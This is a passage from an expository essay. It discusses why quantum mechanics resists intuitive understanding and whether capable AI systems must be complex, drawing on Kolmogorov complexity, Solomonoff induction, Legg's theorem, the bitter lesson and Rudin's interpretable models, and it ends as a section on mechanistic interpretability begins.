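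To explain the device's results, a common origin would have to supply the particles with a set of instructions. The switches are set at random, so the two settings could match on any run. Both particles must therefore carry the same instructions, which must give a colour for each of the three settings. RRG, for example, would mean red at settings 1 and 2 and green at setting 3. There are eight possible sets, and it is easy to check what each implies when the two switches differ.

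| Instructions | Settings 1 and 2 | Settings 1 and 3 | Settings 2 and 3 | Share that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR or GGG | Agree | Agree | Agree | 3/3 |
| RRG or GGR | Agree | Differ | Differ | 1/3 |
| RGR or GRG | Differ | Agree | Differ | 1/3 |
| GRR or RGG | Differ | Differ | Agree | 1/3 |

When the settings differ, every set of instructions gives at least a 1/3 chance that the colours agree, because with two colours for three settings, at least two settings must share a colour. Mixing the sets from run to run cannot lower the chance below 1/3, since an average of numbers that are all at least 1/3 is also at least 1/3. In 600 runs with different settings, instructions would produce about 200 agreements or more, while quantum mechanics predicts about 150. Mermin counts all runs, including those with equal settings, and gets an agreement rate of at least 5/9 for instructions and 1/2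 for quantum mechanics. This argument is a version of a theorem that John Bell published in 1964.

Alain Aspect and his colleagues at Orsay, near Paris, tested predictions of this kind in the early 1980s, and their results agreed with quantum mechanics. Moving the two polarisation analysers up to 13 metres apart did not change the results. In one experiment they used sound waves in water to switch the settings so fast that no signal travelling at the speed of light could have carried information about them from one side to the other in time. Aspect later wrote to Physics Today to share the credit with earlier groups, including John Clauser and Stuart Freedman at Berkeley, whose results had already pointed to the same conclusion.

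The calculation and the argument against instructions each take a few lines, and a patient teenager could check both. The reader may still want to know how the photons produce these results. At least one of the assumptions behind the 1/3 must be false, but the calculation does not identify which. The assumptions are that the colours exist before the measurement, that a detector's result does not depend on the far switch, that the switches are independent of the particles, and that each detector gives just one result per run.

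### What people lack when they can calculate

In *Yudkowsky on Physics*, Aspden (2021) recalls taking a couple of courses on quantum mechanics during a mathematics degree. He could do the maths and solve every exam question, and his teachers seemed very pleased with him, but the theory made "absolutely no sense" to him.

Such a person lacks, in part, a picture of what happens. Richard Feynman discussed this in a 1964 lecture, *Probability and Uncertainty*, using an experiment that he thought contained the whole mystery. Electrons fly towards a plate with two holes, and a detector on the far side counts them. They arrive whole, one click at a time. At certain spots, plenty of electrons arrive if either hole is open alone, but hardly any arrive if both are open. The arithmetic is easy. Each hole has a number, which Feynman said physicists call an amplitude "because we do not know what it means".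 If the amplitudes are 1 and −1, squaring gives a relative arrival rate of 1 for either hole alone and (1 − 1)² = 0 for both together. But if an electron goes through one hole, it is hard to see why opening the other should keep it away from the spot. Feynman said that people had tried supposing that the electron splits, or weaves back and forth through the holes, but that nobody had made such an explanation work.

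The results also lack a familiar kind of cause. When two distant things match, people expect either that one affected the other or that something earlier affected both. Instructions from the source would be an earlier cause of this sort, but they cannot explain the results. An influence between the detectors would have to travel faster than light, and nobody could use it to send a message, because each detector on its own flashes red and green at random whatever happens at the other. Mermin tells of a California think tank whose director wrote to the US Defense Department about using the effect for an unjammable submarine radio. The radio could not work, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares the two detectors' records.

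People also disagree about whether the amplitudes describe the photons themselves or only what somebody knows about them. If they describe knowledge, the first flash changes nothing at the far detector and only tells the observer what to expect there. Mermin finds this reassuring until he asks whether it stops anyone wondering why the lights always match.

Nature may not work in ways that people can picture or trace to familiar causes, and those who want such explanations may have to do without them. The disagreement over what the symbols represent is harder to explain as a matter of habit, because it concerns what the world is like if the theory is true.

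### A century without agreement

In 2025, a hundred years after the theory began, Nature emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and asked what they thought it meant. More than 1,100 people replied. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Nature's report, gives the results. The most popular interpretations would each tell a different story about Mermin's device:

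| Interpretation | What happens in the device | Share who favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The photons have no definite colours until someone measures them, and the theory gives the odds | 36% |
| Epistemic | The amplitudes describe information, so the first flash changes what an observer expects at the far detector | 17% |
| Many worlds | Both colours occur at each detector, in different branches of the universe, and the branches match up | 15% |
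| Bohmian mechanics | The particles have definite paths, and a measurement on one side instantly influences the other | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The amplitudes describe something real that collapses by itself, for both photons at once | 4% |

Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The others considered it merely adequate, or a useful tool in some circumstances.

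Of the respondents, 36% said the wavefunction (the full set of amplitudes for an object) represents something real, 47% called it a useful tool, and 8% said it describes subjective beliefs about the results of experiments. Asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits in the two-hole experiment, 31% said yes, 14% said no, and 48% said the question was meaningless. Respondents split evenly on whether a boundary exists between the quantum world and the everyday one, with 45% on each side and 10% unsure. Thirty-nine percent believed in action at a distance, although some may have meant only that an observer's information changes instantly.

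Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and people who enjoy arguing about interpretations were perhaps more likely to reply, so the percentages are a rough guide to what physicists in general think. But only a very unusual bias could make a profession that agreed look this divided. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes a similar spread of opinion among 33 participants at a 2011 conference. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke down Nature's results by career stage and found diverse views at every stage.

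Many physicists may not have thought hard about the question. People who chose the same interpretation often gave conflicting answers to the follow-up questions. Of those who favoured Copenhagen, 29% took the wavefunction to be real and 63% took it to be information. Almost half of the experimental physicists chose Copenhagen, compared with only 20% of respondents who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of the subject. Carlo Rovelli, who founded a rival interpretation, said that physicists who use quantum mechanics in the lab every day do not need to go beyond Copenhagen, but that it is not enough for more probing thought experiments.

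### "Shut up and calculate"

If the theory works and nobody agrees on what it means, one option is to use it and stop asking. Feynman is the most famous source for this advice. In a 1964 lecture he said that plenty of people understood relativity, but "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics." He told his audience to relax and enjoy a description of how nature behaves, and to avoid asking themselves "But how can it be like that?" He said the question led into a blind alley from which nobody had yet escaped. He thought the difficulty was psychological and came from a vain desire to see everything in terms of something familiar. He also told undergraduates in his lectures that he could not make the mystery go away by explaining how the theory works, and would just tell them how it works.

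The slogan "shut up and calculate", which many people also credit to him, seems to be Mermin's, and Mermin did not mean it as advice. In a 1989 magazine column, *What's Wrong with This Pillow?*, Mermin wrote that if he had to sum up in one sentence what the Copenhagen interpretation meant to him, it would be "Shut up and calculate!" His next sentence was "But I won't shut up." He complained that the physicists who learned the theory from its founders had gone out of their way to make it sound ordinary, which discouraged people from exploring some intriguing questions.

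*Could Feynman Have Said This?* (Mermin, 2004) describes how Mermin came across "shut up and calculate" as "Feynman's famous dictum", found it in one of his own old columns, and worried that he had stolen it. He had forgotten writing it. He searched the web and found about a dozen pages that linked the phrase to Feynman, all without a source, and none that credited Mermin. He traced the phrase to his time as a graduate student at Harvard, when he asked his professors what quantum mechanics meant and they told him that he would never get a PhD if he let such frivolities distract him. By 2004 he thought the phrase "snide and mindlessly dismissive", but he said that he had taken the professors' advice and "probably turned out much the better for it."

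The professors had a case, because the interpretations make broadly the same predictions, so a physicist designing a computer chip or a medical scanner rarely has to choose between them. After the Second World War, the US government spent heavily on developing uses of quantum mechanics, and this work succeeded while the philosophical questions were left for later. Renato Renner, who works on the foundations, told Nature that there is nothing wrong with just calculating and that "we wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me."

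Nobody knows in advance which questions are frivolous. In 1954 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to Born about Einstein, who believed that particles have definite properties whether or not anyone measures them. Pauli thought this was like asking how many angels can sit on the point of a needle, since nobody could ever know about such properties. The instructions in the device are properties of this kind, because a single run reveals at most two of the three entries. Ten years later Bell took seriously the question that other physicists had learned to leave alone. He showed that the existence of such properties would affect the results of experiments, so the question could be tested in a laboratory. In 1991 Artur Ekert used Bell's theorem to design a way of sending secret keys that exposes eavesdroppers.

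Bell relied on calculation too. His theorem compares the results that would be possible if particles carried instructions with the results that quantum mechanics predicts, which other people had worked out how to calculate. "Shut up and calculate" is reasonable advice for a student finishing a thesis and for most working physicists on most days, but if the whole profession had followed it, nobody would have found Bell's theorem.

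Feynman did not really understand quantum mechanics either. Mermin points out that in the article that launched quantum computing, Feynman said the theory still made him nervous. He could not define the real problem, so he suspected there was none, but he was not sure.

### "A problem with your intuitions"

Yudkowsky rejects both the advice and the idea that the theory is mysterious. *Quantum Explanations*, the April 2008 essay that began his series for beginners, argues that teachers do harm by telling students that quantum mechanics is supposed to be confusing. Confusion, he writes, exists "in our models of the world, not in the world itself", a point he also made about intelligence eight months later. The essay adds that quantum mechanics was around for billions of years before there were people, and that if it seems bizarre, "that is a problem with your intuitions".

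Yudkowsky blames much of the trouble on the order in which teachers present the subject. They follow its history, in which physicists first took matter for tiny billiard balls, then for waves, then for billiard balls again. He compares this to starting chemistry students on the four elements. An electron is a different sort of thing from either a ball or a wave, with its own mathematics, and it doesn't switch between the two. He wants students to begin with the mathematics and get used to it until they think like natives of a quantum universe. But in a related essay on Read the Sequences, he warns that anyone who pretends quantum physics feels natural when it feels strange is only denying their confusion.

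Yudkowsky and Feynman agree more than they seem to. Both trace the difficulty of quantum mechanics to a wish to see electrons as something familiar. Feynman wants people to give up that wish and tolerate the strangeness, while Yudkowsky thinks the theory will stop seeming strange with the right training. Yudkowsky says Feynman's remark that nobody understands the theory was once true but no longer is.

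That last claim depends on an interpretation. Yudkowsky teaches quantum mechanics as a realist, taking the equations to describe what is out there, and his series goes on to defend many worlds. He warns readers that a sizable community of scientists disagrees, but guesses that realism is probably the majority view among theoretical physicists. Nature's survey gives him little support, though it came 17 years later and included experimenters as well as theorists. Only 36% of respondents thought the wavefunction was real, and 15% favoured many worlds. He may still be right about many worlds, but a student who becomes comfortable with the theory in his way has adopted one answer to a disputed question, and that comfort is not evidence that the answer is correct.

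When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay on LessWrong, a commenter similarly objected that many worlds makes quantum mechanics seem intuitive only until you ask how the worlds can split consistently with relativity when several events are far apart. On Physics Forums, A. Neumaier argued that presenting the theory as weird sells well to the public but hinders students, who then have to unlearn the weirdness. In reply, craigi accepted that the mathematics is solid, but said the theory will stay weird even to experts as long as they cannot agree on how it applies to reality.

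Mermin's device also makes it hard to dismiss the puzzle as a leftover of intuitions about objects like billiard balls. The argument for 1/3 uses only counting and a few assumptions, with no picture of particles or waves. Mermin (1981) presented the device without any quantum theory to show that the world itself is peculiar, not only the theory. Yudkowsky would reasonably object to the word "peculiar", since the photons are behaving as photons always have. But a person who feels entirely at home with them still has to say which assumption is false, and more practice will not help, because nobody has established which one it is.

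People tend to confuse two difficulties with quantum mechanics. One is that beginners are not used to amplitudes, and education can help a great deal with that. The other is how to interpret the mathematics, which is an open question even for experts. In Nature's survey, 86% of respondents thought it valuable to look for a physical or intuitive interpretation, and 58% expected experiments to help decide between the candidates.

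### Unfamiliar things and long things

Good concepts can make a short theory much easier to understand. In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes quantum mechanics as a generalisation of probability theory to complex numbers, called amplitudes, whose squared sizes give the probabilities. Somebody who already knows probability can then learn one change to a familiar subject instead of a list of odd rules. Unlike ordinary probabilities, which are never negative, amplitudes can cancel, which is why fewer electrons arrive at some places when the second hole opens.

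Practice also makes quantum mechanics easier to grasp. A physicist who has worked with polarised light for years can often tell roughly what an experiment will do before calculating anything, and the philosopher Henk de Regt considers a theory intelligible when scientists can do this. Halpern (2019), a quantum physicist, has a friend who reads books on the subject but suspects that humans can't understand it because it is too weird. She replies that quantum physics does defy expectations drawn from everyday life, but that people can still gain an intuition for it. Similarly, the English mathematician Francis Maseres wanted in 1758 to keep negative numbers out of algebra because they made no sense to him, but children now use them to read thermometers.

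None of this helps with something that is merely long. An expert finds each graph in the proof of the four-colour theorem easier than a beginner does, but there are still 1,834 of them. Reading a billion of a network's weights at one per second would take about 32 years, and the reader would not remember the early ones by the end. To understand something long, people need a shorter description of it. Compression keeps all the information, but it works only if there is some pattern to exploit. A summary can always be short because its writer chooses what to leave out, but what is left out may matter later.

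A trained network could be hard to understand because its concepts are unfamiliar or because it has too many rules to follow. A chess network might rely on a few concepts that no human player has ever used, which people could perhaps learn with effort, as they learn to work with amplitudes in quantum mechanics. Or it might rely on a million small rules, each of which any club player would recognise. The weights would look much the same in both cases, so people can't tell which kind of difficulty they face just because they look at the weights and don't understand them.

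## Whether a capable system has to be complex

Many people assume that a sufficiently capable system must rely on a huge number of rules. To judge whether they are right, we need to know which part of an AI system is supposed to be complex and how to measure its complexity.

### Description length

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the standard measure of complexity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length in bits of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that prints x.

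Writing out a million digits of pi takes about 3.3 million bits. A program of a few hundred characters can calculate them, so their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints them, is at most a few thousand bits. A record of a million coin flips takes a million bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can print it. This is because there are 2ⁿ possible records of n flips, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs more than 20 bits shorter than the record. Each program prints at most one record, so fewer than one record in a million has a program that much shorter.

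Switching to another programming language changes K, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which is the same for every string. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the difference for any one string can be as large as you like, depending on the languages chosen. Somebody could design a language in which a single command prints a particular record of coin flips, so we have to choose the language before we look at the string.

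No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Finding a short program for a string shows that its complexity is low, but nobody can verify that a string's complexity is high, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. There may always be a short program that nobody has thought of, as there would be for the digits of pi if we did not recognise them. So failing to find a short description of a large network does not prove that there isn't one. Anyone who thinks capable systems have to be complex needs a more general argument.

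### The learner, the trained system and the theory

An AI system involves at least three things that could be short or long: the learning procedure that sets the weights, the resulting trained system, and the theory that would explain how that system works. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Roberts (2021) calculates in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* that they would fill 700 gigabytes. Programmers have written training procedures for models of this kind in a few hundred lines of code, not counting standard software libraries. Nobody has a theory of how GPT-3 works, so nobody knows how long one would be.

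Even a trained system can be less complex than it looks. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules, and ended up with tens of millions of weights. If the training run is exactly repeatable, the training program, the rules of chess and the starting value of the random number generator determine every weight, so together they form a complete and fairly short description of the network. But they don't help anyone understand how AlphaZero chooses a move. The only known way to get the weights from this description is to repeat the training, which used thousands of specialised chips. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, ignores how long that program takes to run, but a useful theory has to give people answers without that much computation.

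A description of this kind would be much longer for a language model, because it would have to include all the text the model learned from. But researchers can also compress many trained networks directly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses this to explain why a network with more weights than training examples can still do well on new data. For error rates between 0 and 1, a standard result is

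R ≤ R̂ + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where R is the expected error rate on new data, R̂ is the error rate on the training data, K is the complexity of the trained network in bits, and n is the number of independent training examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Nobody can calculate K, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on it. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits will have an error rate on new data at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. For a network that needs a million bits, the margin is about 59 points, which guarantees very little.

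According to Wilson, large networks often fit their data well and still compress into small files, so a huge number of weights does not by itself make a network complex. A compressed file is no easier to read than the weights, though. Wilson also accepts that other aspects of deep learning are still mysterious, such as how networks learn useful representations of their data.

### An ideal predictor in one line

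In 1964 Solomonoff published a method that predicts extremely well and takes only a line to state. Suppose that we have seen a string x of 0s and 1s and want to predict the next symbol. We consider every program whose output begins with x, and give a program p that is |p| bits long a weight of 2^(−|p|), so that each extra bit halves the weight. The total is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over all the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely add unused bits to another. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

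For example, suppose we have seen 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints 010101 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If it turns out to be 1, the shorter program no longer fits and the longer one makes all later predictions.

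Sterkenburg gives a short proof of why this works so well. Each time a symbol appears, a predictor gets a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to that symbol, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The sum M(x) includes every predictor that a computer could run, each with some weight, so M(x) is at least a rival's weight w times the probability that the rival gives to x. Taking logarithms shows that the total penalty for Solomonoff's method exceeds the rival's by at most −log₂ w, however long the sequence. For a rival with a weight of 2^(−1,000), that limit is 1,000 bits.

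*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that universal induction covers essentially any conceivable natural environment, because a computer could in principle simulate anything that follows precise rules. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) write that general-purpose learners of this sort fit easily into 100 lines of Python. A complete specification of an extraordinarily capable predictor can therefore be very short.

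But those 100 lines would need infinite computing power. Adding up the weights exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print another symbol and which will run forever without doing so, and Turing's result rules out a general way to tell. People can approximate the method by giving each program a time limit, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no approximation a computer could run has the same long-run behaviour as the original.

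Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs is what makes the ideal good. The proof above works however the weights are assigned, as long as every rival has some. The practical advice is then to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Solomonoff's formula is good evidence that we can describe ideal prediction briefly, but we learn much less from it about how to predict well with a real computer.

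### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a program that a computer can run could be as elegant and general as Solomonoff's method. He allowed the program unlimited time, memory and data, and counted it as learning a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes.

His proof begins by constructing a sequence that a given predictor p cannot learn. Each symbol is the opposite of what p predicts from the symbols before it, so p is always wrong. For example, suppose p first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The sequence starts with 1, so p guesses 1 next and the second symbol is 0. Continuing this way gives 101010….

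This sequence, which we can call ω, is hardly more complex than p, because a program for it needs only a copy of p and a few lines to reverse the predictions. In symbols, K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, where c is the length of those few lines. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with complexity up to n. It cannot learn ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n. Therefore

K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn every sequence with complexity up to a million bits must be about a million bits long. Legg also showed that for sequences with complexity up to n bits, a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough, so this lower bound is nearly exact.

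Legg then proved that no one can identify these predictors by mathematical proof once n is large. Suppose a program searches through every possible proof in some fixed system of axioms until it finds one showing that a particular predictor can learn every sequence with complexity up to n, and then prints that predictor. The program needs to contain only the axioms, code for checking proofs and the number n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits to write. If the search ever succeeded, this short program would describe a predictor that cannot be described in much less than n bits. For large n that is a contradiction, so no such proof exists, even though the predictors do. Legg estimates the limit at around n = 1,000, which is only 125 bytes. He concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

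The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including ones that nobody will ever meet, so it doesn't prove that powerful AI has to be complex. Legg also showed that one short predictor, which tries out more and more programs for longer and longer, can learn any sequence that some program generates fast enough to reach the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. By the 300th symbol, this limit allows about 10⁹⁰ steps, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The sequences that force a predictor to be long are therefore practically impossible to compute.

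Legg's short predictor is far too slow to use. Legg notes that his bound also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, but by those measures a short program can count as complex because it is slow. His results leave open whether a program that is both short and fast could learn to predict most of what happens in our world.

The theorem is also about the learning procedure before it has any data. The programs that train neural networks are short, so there must be fairly simple sequences that they cannot learn, yet these programs are very useful. People also do not need a proof about every sequence up to a given complexity to understand how a program works.

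### Why the world can be learned

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to make a simple general learner even less plausible. One of them is that all learners have the same accuracy on unseen examples, averaged over every possible problem.

Roberts illustrates the size of the difficulty using images of nine pixels, each black or white. There are 2⁹ = 512 such images and 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) ways to label them "cat" or "not cat". Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels of 511 images. Exactly two labellings fit what it has seen, and they differ only on the last image. If all labellings are equally likely, the learner has a 50% chance of labelling that image correctly, whatever method it uses.

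A learner that prefers simple patterns can do well on a great many real problems because, as Goldblum and colleagues argue, these are nothing like a random choice from all possible problems. Almost every possible way to label a dataset is as incompressible as a record of coin flips, while the labels people care about depend on features such as whiskers and pointed ears. This argument answers a common reading of the no free lunch theorems, which is that every kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner and that general intelligence would therefore be a large collection of special tools.

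Researchers tested whether neural networks are biased towards simplicity. They turned tables of data, on airline delays for example, into images and used them to train networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalised well, although the images had no spatial structure. GPT-3 also gave higher probabilities to number sequences with short descriptions, and the tendency was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained language models with random weights gave simple sequences higher probabilities.

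Sterkenburg finds results of this kind interesting but warns against treating the networks' preference as universal. Every learner a computer can run favours some patterns over others. Researchers still have to find out which patterns a given network favours and where that helps. The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner must make assumptions about the world, but those assumptions could be short.

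Roberts, a theoretical physicist, explains why short assumptions can explain so much in physics. A physical theory lists the basic variables of a system, called its degrees of freedom, and specifies which of them interact and how strongly. Someone has to measure each of these strengths. The table applies his count of them to a system of 1,000 variables, arranged where necessary in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid.

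| Which variables can interact | Number of strengths to measure | With 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Any group of any size | About 2ᴺ | About 10³⁰¹ |
| Groups of at most k (here 4) | About Nᵏ/k! | About 40 billion |
| Only neighbours in d dimensions (here 3) | Nd | 3,000 |
| Only neighbours, with the same strength everywhere | A constant | 1 |

With no restrictions on how things interact, physicists would have to perform nearly every possible experiment to find the strengths of all the interactions. The theory would then be a list of results and would predict nothing. Real physics is *sparse*, meaning it has far fewer strengths to measure than experiments to predict. This is because things directly affect only what is near them, and the laws are the same on the Moon as on Earth. Once physicists have measured the electric charge, they can predict the result of almost any experiment with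 light and matter. Roberts speculates that observers who can only experiment on what is near them may need a world like this to exist.

A sparse system looks simple only when it is described in the right variables. Roberts thinks a network's weights are the wrong variables, and that researchers should instead describe how its outputs on different inputs are related. For D training inputs, a general description of this kind has about 2ᴰ terms. If the layers are infinitely wide, about D² terms are enough, much as a gas with a vast number of molecules obeys a simple law. By this measure, a network with infinitely many weights is easier to describe than a smaller one.

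But infinitely wide networks cannot learn new features from their data, so they lack much of what makes deep learning work. Roberts and his collaborators add a correction for finite width, which raises the number of terms to about D⁴. Their theory describes how networks with random starting weights typically behave and how a network's shape affects learning. It helps explain the learning procedure, but it doesn't show what a particular trained network has learned.

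Much of the information people want from AI systems is also less regular than physics. A system that can recall the ten-digit phone numbers of a million strangers has to store about 33 million bits, if the numbers follow no pattern. Hanson's remark about a "mass of details" is right about this kind of information. But the program that looks up the numbers can be short and easy to understand, so a system can contain a lot of information and still use it in a simple way.

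### Short rules without shortcuts

A short description of a system may not help anyone predict what it will do. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process *computationally irreducible* if going through its steps is the quickest way to find out what it will do.

Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30. It starts with a row of white cells that has one black cell in the middle, and each new row follows from the one above. A cell takes the old colour of its left neighbour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. Although the rule fits in one sentence, the middle column looks random, and nobody knows a quick way to calculate the colour of its billionth cell. Irreducibility is about how long it takes to work something out, so it does not imply complexity in Kolmogorov's sense.

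Salamon and colleagues discuss Wolfram's idea together with a 1967 theorem by Manuel Blum on the limits of any general method for speeding up computations. They take the two to suggest that no finite intelligence, human or artificial, can gain predictive insight into every possible system. If so, running a network may be the quickest way to find out exactly what it will output. People could still know other important things about it. For example, a programmer who doesn't know which move a chess program will choose can still be sure that the move will be legal.

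### Brains, chess and the bitter lesson

These mathematical results do not settle whether *efficient* intelligence follows from a few simple principles. Salamon and her colleagues, writing for the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, looked for evidence in brains, human culture and the history of AI. They contrasted two views. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, joked that the recipe for a machine as intelligent as a person was "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming first. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife, a collection of specialized tools that evolution added one at a time.

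Larger brains tend to go with higher intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could get more intelligence by adding more of the same structures. If intelligence were nothing but special tools, extra brain tissue should not help much, because copying existing tools would not produce new ones. Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates and cephalopods such as octopuses. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses resembled a flatworm, so complex learning seems fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system.

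Other evidence points towards special tools. People are very good at tasks their ancestors had to do, such as seeing and finding their way around, but poor at long mental arithmetic, which their ancestors did not need. Human communities have become more capable through particular inventions such as potato farming, as well as general ones such as the scientific method. AI has also advanced through both special tricks, such as Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages, and general frameworks. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence "weakly" favours simple principles, and called it extremely preliminary.

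They expected that simple principles, if they existed, would lead to a conceptual breakthrough and to AI that people could understand, and that without such principles progress would be gradual and produce black boxes. Language models fit neither description well, because a simple and very general learning procedure has produced black boxes. Brains may be a similar case. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, which is far too little to list the brain's trillions of connections, so evolution must have found a relatively short recipe for growing a brain that can learn. But what an adult brain has learned could still take a very long description.

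Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a similar distinction in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use increasing computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did much better. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should program only the methods by which a machine can discover those contents. Roberts similarly writes that in deep learning, knowledge of the subject has often been useless or even harmful, while the size of the model and the amount of data have mattered most.

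Sutton's examples are strong evidence that short, general methods work, but weaker evidence that what a machine learns must be complex. Researchers failed to write down good rules for recognising speech, but that could be because the rules are long or because people did not think of the right ones.

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models fit his lesson only partly. They use enormous computing power, but they also depend on human knowledge learned from text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, people will supply even less of what future systems know.

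The website of If Anyone Builds It gives Deep Blue, a hand-coded chess machine, as an example of a fully understood AI, and Sutton cites it as an example of the success of search. When it beat Kasparov in 1997, it was examining more than 100 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that covered thousands of features. Its builders could not play as well because they could not search as fast, but they understood why it played well.

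Chess programs with hand-written scoring formulas became far stronger than any human. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, one of the best of these programs, made it considerably stronger by adding a small neural network to score positions. To gain that strength, they had to accept a part that they had not written and could not easily read.

### Three rules and 130 factors

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that people usually have to make such a trade. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more accurate models are necessarily harder to interpret. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with these rules:

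1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. In all other cases, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and their default had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. They look like something a person might have jotted down, but a machine-learning algorithm called CORELS found them. It searches for the list that minimises

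share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

The extra factors in COMPAS may do harm. Rudin points out that court staff make typing errors when they enter the data. If they get each of 130 entries wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, but Rudin notes that it does not seem especially complicated. Experts designed it without machine learning, and judging by its documentation, people could probably interpret it if the company published it.

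Understanding a model can also make it more accurate. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On the same data, different algorithms varied in accuracy by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well.

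Rudin has a general argument for why simple models might do well in so many fields. Limited data cannot single out one best model, and very different algorithms often reach about the same accuracy. She calls the collection of all models that do about equally well the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand.

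This is a good reason to look for a simple model before buying a complicated one, but it does not prove that a simple one exists. Whether somebody is arrested again depends on many things that court records don't contain, so even the best models make many mistakes, and it is not surprising that a short list of rules can match them. In other tasks, the data may contain much more that a complicated model can use. Rudin makes her claim mainly about structured data, where each column already means something, such as a person's age or number of prior offences.

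Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. She and her colleagues have tried to make image networks more interpretable without losing those gains. One of their networks identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network they based it on. A user can see which parts it compared and how much each counted towards the answer. But a deep network still calculates the similarities, and the user cannot see why it treats two heads as alike.

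Language is harder still because a sentence has no ready-made columns. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can answer questions or write essays as well as a language model. Many language models may be equally good, but there may still be no short one among them, because any model that can answer questions about history has to get the facts from somewhere. Developers could move many of those facts into a readable database, but they do not yet know how much of the remaining skill could be written as rules that a person could follow.

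## What researchers have found inside trained networks

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reverse-engineer the computation inside trained networks, often beginning with tasks so small that they can check every possible input. In the best-known success, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small network does addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Clocks use the same arithmetic with 12, which is why a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

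### Adding with angles

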